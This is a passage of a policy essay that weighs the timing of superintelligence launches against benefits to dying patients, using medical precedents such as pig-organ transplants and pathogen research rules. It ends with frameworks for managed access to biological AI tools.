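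Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. Discounting later years by 3 percent a year favours a later launch, unless life after launch would be so much better that discounting favours an earlier one. Extra years may also be worth less to people who already expect many. Few people, for example, would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Allowing for this makes the best delay longer, but long delays are still best only when the initial risk is very high and safety work makes slow but real progress.

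### What the paper says about old and ill people

Bostrom accepts that no launch date suits everyone. Other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He also considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Sick people have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a safer one, so giving their interests extra weight makes the best launch date earlier.

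On another view, a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. This would favour a later launch, because the young would have the most to lose. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unattractive in old age because they now come with illness and loneliness, which successful AI might remove. Even under present conditions, many old people value their time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

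That answers the idea of a full life well, but the prioritarian argument has another weakness. Bostrom judges who is worse off by people's prospects without superintelligence. A five-year-old who died in a failed launch would have had a far shorter life than most of the patients a successful launch could have saved. Someone who gives priority to those who end up worst off might therefore want to wait.

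### A brief pause before full deployment

Safety researchers can study only weaker systems until a superintelligent one exists. They can then test it directly and use it in their work, so Bostrom expects the risk to fall quickly for weeks or months and then more slowly. He therefore suggests moving fast towards the capability and pausing before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his models the best pause often lasts a few months or years, and in many of them it is also best to speed up development before the pause.

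One version of the model adds safety tests. The developer launches sooner if the system passes and keeps working on it if it fails, which gives better outcomes than fixing the launch date in advance. Bostrom warns that tests are useful only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

Bostrom thinks the least troublesome kind of pause is one in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But the developer would have to show this restraint when competition was fiercest. Bostrom also puts today's leads at a few months, so the pause could easily end before the safety work was finished.

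Longer pauses need governments, and Bostrom lists many ways for them to go wrong:

- A pause that comes too early looks pointless and makes people less willing to pause later.
- An exemption for national security moves the work to the military, where the public sees less of it.
- Development continues secretly or in less cooperative countries.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances suddenly when the pause ends.
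- A temporary pause turns into a permanent ban, or enforcing it requires a dangerous amount of state control.

One critic called most of Bostrom's warnings about a pause strawmen and thought a pause in 2026 was much less likely to come too early than one in 2023. The warnings are plausible, and a badly designed pause could make dying patients wait longer without making anyone safer. But Bostrom does not estimate how likely these failures are, so his list cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good.

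### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and the person-affecting view gives that loss no weight. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if it made extinction less likely. He defends the new paper as one part of a fuller moral view, and argues that governments come closer to serving living citizens than to serving all possible future people. His critics reply that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity survives.

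Even a modest concern for future generations changes the result a lot. One critic reran the timing model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations' sake. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 percent and safety work removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, this assumption moves the launch from about 9 years away to about 22 and lowers the risk at launch from 32 to 16 percent.

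The same critic noticed that the simple formula treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone the same as killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous, yet it would at least leave some people to continue the species. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting a technology advance, even if the expected results are equal. He may be right, but he is then relying on something other than life expectancy, which supports the critics' complaint that life expectancy is too narrow a basis for the decision.

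### Parents who want their children to survive

Many dying people care more about their children than about their own remaining years. Bostrom replies that the effects of such concern on when people want AI launched roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and younger people may want an earlier one for their parents'.

That reply still measures everyone's interests in expected years of life. In the example with a 20 percent catastrophe risk, launching today gives a mother with a 50 percent yearly risk of death and her healthy ten-year-old each an 80 percent chance of a very long life. Waiting 20 years would raise the child's chance to about 97 percent and cut the mother's to almost zero. By this measure, she should choose to launch today even if the child's chances mattered four times as much to her as her own.

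But launching today also means a one in five chance that the child dies at ten. Many parents would refuse that risk because, above all, they want the child to grow up. Bostrom's simplest calculation gives little weight to losing an ordinary remaining life of 40 years, because it values that life at only about 3 percent of a 1,400-year one.

Häggström expects that most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse to live to 1,000. This is plausible given what patients say about real diseases. People with multiple system atrophy would accept a median risk of only 1 percent for a cure. Anyone who would refuse a risk above 1 percent to live 1,400 years instead of 40 must either value the longer life barely 1 percent more or care about something besides length of life.

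Häggström thinks it is paternalistic to tell such people that they have misunderstood their own interests. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for ignoring consent.

### Whether the cures would come in time

The 1,400 years depend on superintelligence producing effective treatments and on everyone getting them. Critics of the costs-of-caution essay pointed out that many poor people already die of diseases that medicine can cure. Others noted that researchers designed the COVID-19 vaccines quickly but needed much longer to test, manufacture and distribute them.

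DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026), a Chinese article on the progress of AI medicine, describes how much work remains. Anthropic's Claude designed proteins to bind to chosen targets, and laboratory tests confirmed that 354 of the 1,320 designs did so, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable results. Binding to a target is only an early step in developing a drug. Rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung disease, is much further along. AI helped to find its target and design the molecule, and the drug entered phase 3 in July 2026 after encouraging results in a 12-week trial of 71 patients.

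These results come from systems far weaker than the ones Bostrom has in mind. Defenders of the costs-of-caution argument think vast numbers of superhuman researchers could also speed up the slow steps, for example by planning production or finding reliable ways to test drugs without human trials. That may happen, but it is hard to see how anyone could be sure that a treatment prevents disease for decades without waiting that long.

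A delay between the launch and the cures matters most to the people who need the cures soonest. If treatments arrived three years after a successful launch today, the very ill patient's chance of living to receive them would fall from 80 to 10 percent, while the average person's would fall only to 78 percent. An early launch helps the dying much more than everyone else only if the cures follow almost immediately.

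Bostrom accepts that medicine might also improve without superintelligence, which would make waiting less harmful. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90 percent, a 50-year delay would do less harm than a ten-year delay does now. Even halving the death rate in his model would move the best launch date in the 20 percent example from about eight months away to six and a half years away.

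Critics object that Bostrom treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. He answers that progress against ageing has been slow so far, though less advanced AI might speed it up. He is also doubtful about preserving people's brains until medicine can revive them, because almost nobody has signed up for it.

The critics are right that the argument should give more weight to medical progress from AI short of superintelligence. Such AI has already helped to design a drug that is now in a phase 3 trial, so delaying superintelligence would not leave medicine as it is today. But developers could not simply speed up medical AI and slow down the rest, because AI that is very good at biology is itself dangerous.

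### Whether the public wants this trade

Many Americans hope that AI will cure diseases. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans published by Anthropic (2026), 48 percent put curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI, more than chose anything else. YouGov conducted the survey online in late 2025, according to The Decoder. In an October 2025 poll described by Android Central, 60 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would help solve problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change.

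This hope has not led to support for faster AI development. Most Americans think AI is advancing too fast, according to Pew figures cited by Fortune (2026), and few expect its overall effect over the next two decades to be positive. The most common fear in Anthropic's survey was job loss, at 64 percent. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent a year earlier. In a small informal poll, 6 percent thought building superintelligence was a good idea and 75 percent thought it was a bad one.

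If people followed the reasoning in Bostrom's model, older people would be keener on AI than younger people. Two polls offer some evidence of this. Research!America found that people aged 18 to 24 were more likely than others to see AI as a risk and much less likely to see it as a benefit. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 62 percent of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29 percent of those aged 65 and over. But worries about jobs and the climate could explain much of the difference, and neither poll asked whether people wanted AI sooner for their health.

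It is not clear that most people want to live much longer. *Living to 120 and Beyond*, a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, found that most Americans said they would not want treatments that let them live decades longer. It also found that 51 percent thought treatments that let people live to at least 120 would be bad for society, while 41 percent thought they would be good. Answers seem to depend heavily on the wording of the question. In National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, 61 percent said they would stop their biological age at a particular year if they could, but 64 percent also said they would choose a shorter life free from decline over a longer, frailer one.

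None of these results separates sick people from healthy ones or shows how much risk of catastrophe people would accept for a cure, so they are very little evidence that dying patients form a constituency for faster AI. The Twitter user and the reader with the dying wife show that people close to a fatal illness can disagree about whether AI should move faster.

### Developers' promises of cures

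The father of Anthropic's Dario Amodei died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 to roughly 95 percent within three or four years. Fortune (2025) reports that this gave Amodei a sense of urgency, and that he gets very angry when people call him a "doomer" who wants to slow AI down.

Amodei is nevertheless sceptical about using cures to win people over. *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati) reports that he rejected a suggestion from one of Anthropic's directors for a charm offensive about benefits such as drug discovery. In an August 2026 post on X, reproduced by Willison (2026), he wrote that the claim that AI will cure cancer is "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and that most people think it is deceptive. He added that "actually curing cancer" would work. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis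 of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he pledged to avoid empty promises until AI companies had real achievements to show.

Three months later Anthropic began marketing its shares ahead of a stock-market listing. In its video for investors, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", and that he thought this would take less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Germany's former health minister Karl Lauterbach called such a timetable impossible. Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* reports that drug executives and doctors objected that AI cannot bypass trials and regulatory approval.

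According to Constantin, Amodei argued in the video that a company earns society's permission to operate by handling the risks well. He did not ask for weaker safeguards. But promising investors the end of cancer within ten years gives a company a reason to keep to that schedule, and a humane explanation if it decides not to wait.

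## Risk to third parties and the limits of the comparison with medicine

The dying patient's calculation includes only the patient's own years. In the earlier example, a risky treatment added an average of 2.7 years to the life of someone with one year left. Suppose the same treatment might also start an outbreak that kills 1,000 strangers, each with 40 years left. Those deaths would mean 40,000 lost years of life, so the treatment does more harm than good overall if the chance of an outbreak is above 2.7 ÷ 40,000, or about 1 in 15,000. If the outbreak would kill a million such strangers, the limit is about 1 in 15 million.

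The patient's answer stays the same, because the treatment still adds 2.7 years to their life. Third-party risk is risk to people who neither chose an action nor stand to gain from it. Even a well-informed patient's consent cannot justify this risk, because nobody has asked the people who bear it.

These limits apply when each treatment brings its own risk. Releasing an AI model is different because one decision can help many patients while creating a single shared risk. If a release gave 100,000 patients 2.7 more years each, the total gain of 270,000 years would outweigh a risk of up to about 1 in 150 of killing a million people. Advocates of release can fairly claim this more generous limit. But if vetted users alone could bring the benefit to 90,000 of those patients, opening the model to everyone would add only 27,000 years, which would justify an extra risk of at most 1 in 1,500.

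No regulator could apply such limits directly, since nobody can measure a chance of 1 in 15 million. The calculation also treats causing a death as no worse than failing to prevent one, and many people would want a stricter limit for causing it. On the other hand, societies let people impose small risks on others in an emergency, as when an ambulance runs a red light and endangers pedestrians who never agreed to the risk.

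### Volunteers who could infect other people

When medical researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine, the volunteers consent to the risk, but their families and neighbours do not. According to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, US rules set no specific limit on the risk to people outside a study and do not require their consent. The article reports Holly Fernandez Lynch's objection that this is hard to reconcile with the equal moral standing of participants and bystanders.

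Researchers can avoid the need for bystanders' consent by making the risk to them very small. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes keeping volunteers in strict isolation while they are contagious. Isolation places a considerable burden on the volunteers, but they agreed to it.

Volunteers' consent may not be enough to justify a trial when the risk to other people is too uncertain. An ethics panel considered a trial that would deliberately infect volunteers with Zika, a virus that can damage unborn children. According to *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?*, the panel worried that the risk to volunteers and third parties was uncertain and potentially high. It also questioned how much the trial would add to the many Zika studies already under way.

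### Rules for animal organs

Patients who need an organ resemble the desperate beneficiaries in the rest of this history much more than healthy volunteers do. Miller (2026), in *Pig kidney functions for record 271 days inside man awaiting human transplant*, reported that Tim Andrews did not need dialysis while his pig kidney worked. Two adults with failing hearts received pig hearts under expanded access and lived for 60 and 40 days, according to Contorno, Takemoto and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates*. Several hospitals are now running a trial of pig kidneys.

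The danger to other people comes from viruses. Pigs carry retroviruses in their own DNA, and some of these can infect human cells in the laboratory. Transplant patients also take drugs that suppress the immune system, which could help an animal virus establish itself. HIV, another retrovirus, spread for years before doctors recognised it.

In October 1997 the FDA halted every trial of pig tissue until the developers had sensitive tests for these viruses, plans to follow up patients, and consent forms that explained the danger. In 2001 the US Public Health Service issued a guideline, available from the CDC, that gives transplant patients some unusual duties:

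- They accept health checks for life and let researchers store samples, even if the organ fails or surgeons remove it.
- They explain the possible infections to their close contacts, who should report any serious unexplained illness.
- They do not donate blood, tissue, sperm, eggs or breast milk. The same applies to sexual partners and to household members who share their razors or toothbrushes.
- They tell the researchers when they move house, and discuss an autopsy with their families in advance.

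The guideline also recommends that hospitals keep records and samples for 50 years, and that the pigs come from closed, regularly tested herds. The FDA decided that too little was known about the risk of infection from monkey and ape organs, and told developers not to propose trials until that changed. The patients who might have received those organs were just as ill as those waiting for pig organs, but the FDA treated them differently because of the risk to everyone else.

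The guideline is not legally binding, though the FDA was still collecting records under it in 2025, according to FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request*. Lifelong monitoring also conflicts with the basic research ethics rule that participants may withdraw at any time. Some ethicists have proposed a Ulysses contract, a consent that the patient cannot later revoke. It is named after the Greek hero who ordered his sailors to keep him tied to the mast even if he begged for release.

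Denner (2026), in *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, argues that such contracts are unnecessary because patients need immunosuppressive drugs and regular care to keep the organ working, so they will keep seeing their doctors. This is convincing for someone with a pig heart, who would die without it, but less so for a kidney patient, who can go back to dialysis after losing the organ and then has much less reason to keep attending checks for a pig virus. Contorno and colleagues note that monitoring may have to continue after surgeons remove the organ. If the patient is a baby, the parents would be agreeing to decades of monitoring.

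Screening the animals can fail too. The first patient to receive a pig heart caught a pig virus from it, and the virus contributed to his death. Denner blames the use of an unsuitable test, when better ones had existed since 2016. Other people were probably safe because this virus does not infect human cells, but the screening had still missed a known virus.

The rules have allowed the research to continue but put much of the burden of protecting others on patients. Few people have lived for long with a pig organ, so nobody knows how well lifelong monitoring would work for thousands of patients.

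### Rules for research on dangerous pathogens

The US government has been stricter about experiments that could make a germ more dangerous. On 20 July 2026 the White House approved a policy that replaced a 2024 oversight system (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The policy bars federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society in any of seven ways, including by helping a germ spread, making it resist treatment, or recreating an extinct one (United States Government, 2026).

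Research that might fall into these categories goes to an independent review body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work could qualify, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report banned research can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

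Under the policy, only senior officials can request a faster review, and only for a declared public health or agricultural emergency or for national security. It has no equivalent provision for patients who will die before an ordinary review ends.

Some scientists who want tighter rules on risky pathogen research think the new U.S. rules are too vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said they could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. An ASM officer told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

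The case of tuberculosis research suggests that this concern is justified. The government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article about the dispute. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspensions continue until agencies issue their guidance and set up the new reviews. People with drug-resistant tuberculosis also desperately need the benefits of research, and they may never learn which suspended project could have helped them.

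The policy also leaves a large gap for AI. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even using software to design new germs, unless a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concerns is involved. It restricts federal funding, so it does not ban privately funded experiments either. A university can therefore lose federal funding for making a virus more contagious in the laboratory, but the controls on designing such a virus with AI depend largely on the AI's developer.

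### How far the comparison between drugs and AI holds

Pig organs fall between an ordinary drug and an AI model with advanced biology skills:

| | Most drugs | Pig organs | Advanced AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may be harmed | Mainly the patient | The patient, close contacts and possibly strangers | Possibly very many strangers |
| Can the release be reversed? | Sales can stop, though past harm remains | Surgeons can remove the organ, but an infection may have spread | The developer can withdraw a hosted model, but not downloaded copies |
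| Who decides? | The FDA, in the United States | The FDA, in the United States | Mostly each developer |
| Can anyone measure the harm afterwards? | Often, with a comparison group | Partly, through long monitoring | Rarely, because misuse is uncommon and hidden |
| What does the patient need? | The drug itself | The organ itself | Usually only the treatment that the model helps to design |

The case for AI developers learning from drug regulation can start with requests that carry almost no risk to strangers. A team looking for the splicing fault in one girl's gene is not close to making a weapon. If a safeguard blocks that team, the girl may die because of a delay that nobody records, just as patients die waiting for a good drug. Interviews for the *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, suggest that safeguards often get in the way of beneficial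 work.

The evidence of danger is also mixed. In one randomised trial that NTI describes, language models gave novices no statistically significant help with hands-on laboratory tasks, but another study found substantial help with biology tasks on a computer. Pig-organ transplants show that a regulator can manage a risk of contagion without banning the treatment. Blocking one company's model delays patients and protects hardly anyone if anyone can already download a model with the same skill.

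These are good arguments against blocking most of biology, but much weaker ones against blocking the few skills that could help someone start an epidemic. The trial with novices tested models from around mid-2025, which today's models far surpass, and it cannot show what a trained biologist could do with a model.

A regulator that approves a useless drug can also discover the mistake and withdraw it, as the FDA did with Avastin for breast cancer, but AI developers may not get that chance. As with five patients who take a new treatment safely, five years without a biological attack would be compatible with a risk of 45 percent each year. Developers can learn something from failed attacks, but the first successful one could kill more people than all drug disasters combined. As NTI points out, there is no agreed level of acceptable risk, so it is unclear how to respond to a worrying test result.

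The most serious difference from medicine is that AI developers must guard against people who lie about their needs to harm others. An attacker who wants help making a virus has good reason to pose as the parent of a sick child, whereas nobody fakes ALS to get an experimental drug and hurt strangers with it. If developers made exceptions for urgent stories without verifying them, attackers would use such stories to get help.

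The comparison with medicine therefore holds only when the worst outcome would be confined to the patient who accepted the risk, even though the patient's need is just as urgent when others could be harmed. The final row of the table shows an option that medicine lacks, which is for someone else to hold the dangerous capability and give the patient only the result. A patient who needs a risky drug has to take it, but KJ Muldoon needed a gene editor, not the ability to design one.

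### NTI's framework for biological AI tools

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for NTI, proposes four levels of risk for specialised AI tools trained on biological data. A tool's level depends mainly on how much it could help someone cause harm. The level rises if the tool draws on new laboratory data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms.

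The checks also depend on whether people use the tool through hosted access, where it stays on the developer's or a platform's computers, or download the full model.

| Level and example | Hosted access | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. General model of proteins or genomes, not tested in the laboratory | Anyone | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
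| 3. Designs gene-therapy viruses that evade existing immunity | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | The same, plus a link to science and a reason for access |
| 4. Trained on dangerous pathogens and new data about their variants | Identified users with a link to science and a reason for access | The same, plus a specific, documented project |

Above level 1, hosting a tool always reduces the checks by one step. This is sensible because nobody can monitor or recall downloaded copies. Hosting also helps people who lack the computers or expertise to run the model themselves.

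The level 3 example is close to what a family with Duchenne might want, since a patient's existing immunity can rule out gene therapy. A parent might qualify for hosted access, because Carter and Butchello count membership of a relevant group as an affiliation, and a patient foundation could be one. At level 4, reviewers would look for publications, conference talks or a company with a relevant mission. They could accept a reasonable explanation instead, but a parent would find it much harder to persuade them.

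DNA manufacturers use similar checks. For orders that resemble a pathogen or toxin, they often ask for proof that the customer's institution is genuine and a signature from its biosafety officer. These checks are stricter than even the level 4 checks, because the manufacturer ships physical material while an AI tool produces only a design. Reliable screening of DNA orders would make it safer to give more people access to design tools. Screening is still voluntary in the United States, though NTI reports that two senators introduced a bill in February 2026 to make it compulsory. Most screening also relies on similarity to known threats, and AI can design working sequences that resemble none of them.

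The framework has practical problems as well. Small university laboratories may not have the staff to check users year after year. A general model such as Claude has skills at several levels, so its developer would have to apply the levels to each request rather than to the whole model. The level does not depend on how urgently someone needs a tool, and it shouldn't, since a virus designed for a good reason can be as dangerous as any other. Urgency should instead affect how fast people get an answer and how much help they get in qualifying.

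### Ways to serve urgent need without a general release

The simplest arrangement is to give the capability to vetted users, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do. Medicine's closest precedent is the return of thalidomide. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a complication of leprosy. The agency required doctors, pharmacists and patients to register, and women who could become pregnant to take regular pregnancy tests. American doctors later prescribed it widely for a blood cancer, without a second epidemic of birth defects.

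So vetting can protect third parties, but none of those patients was trying to cause birth defects, whereas AI companies have to keep out people who lie or steal access. According to NTI, unauthorised users reportedly gained access to an earlier Mythos model within days of its announcement in April 2026. Most of the people whom vetting wrongly excludes lack a well-known employer. Carter and Butchello warn of a bias against newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the global South, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than an automatic check to decide who gets access.

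A vetted hospital or charity could also run the model for a patient. The family would provide the patient's genome and medical records, and the institution would return an analysis or a treatment design without giving the family access to the model. This resembles expanded access, where the main obstacle is finding a willing doctor and company rather than persuading the FDA.

Most families live far from a hospital like KJ's, so they would face the same obstacle here unless somebody paid institutions to take outside cases. But sending data is much easier than moving a sick child, so one well-funded centre could serve a whole country. This would also give far fewer people direct access to the dangerous capability than vetting each family would. Of these arrangements, this one best suits the desperate beneficiary.

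Some requests will not fit any standing programme, so developers could also grant exemptions case by case, with a deadline and an appeal. Deadlines worked for the FDA mainly because user fees also paid for more staff, so a deadline without extra reviewers would probably just lead to hasty decisions. Even more important, if a reviewer misses the deadline on a request that could endanger strangers, the request should go to a second reviewer rather than be approved by default, as new drugs were before 1962.

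Appeals are biased toward approval, because only refused applicants will appeal, and the strangers whom a wrong approval endangers don't know about it. The appeal panel should therefore include someone whose job is to argue for those strangers. Companies would also need to tell one another about suspicious applicants. If each of four companies independently had a 2 percent chance of wrongly approving an attacker, an attacker who applied to all four would have about an 8 percent chance of being approved by at least one. Even a well-run process would shut out patients who have only days to live and families who cannot write a technical application without help.

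Everyone who gets special access could be required to report how they used it and what happened to the patient. Medicine has often failed to enforce such duties, as the overdue confirmatory trials and the sparse public reports on right to try show. The 2001 transplant guideline set out plans for a national database, starting with a pilot, because no single hospital would see enough patients to notice a pattern.

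For AI, the reports should also include how many people asked the developer for an exemption, how many got one, and how long they waited. Nobody outside the companies can now tell how many patients the safeguards affect, so these figures would be the first real evidence for either side of the argument. The reports would be less useful for detecting misuse, because an attacker would file a false report or none. The reporting requirement might also deter families who want privacy and startups that treat their methods as trade secrets.

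A reporting requirement is easier to enforce if permission expires without the reports. Under accelerated approval, a drug stays on the market until the FDA acts against it. The European Union's conditional approvals last one year, and the company has to apply for renewal. Ending one can still be slow. The EU's medicines agency first recommended against renewing approval of the Duchenne drug ataluren in September 2023, but the European Commission did not end the approval until March 2025, after families had campaigned to keep it.

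Ending access to a hosted model is much easier than withdrawing a drug, because no patient has to stop taking anything. But when a permission expires, the user keeps any designs already saved, and expiry has no effect on a downloaded model. Expiry could also hurt slow projects. A bespoke therapy takes one to two years to make, so a six-month permission would run out at least once, and perhaps three times, before the child's first dose. Renewal should therefore be quick for a team that has filed its reports and shown no sign of misuse.
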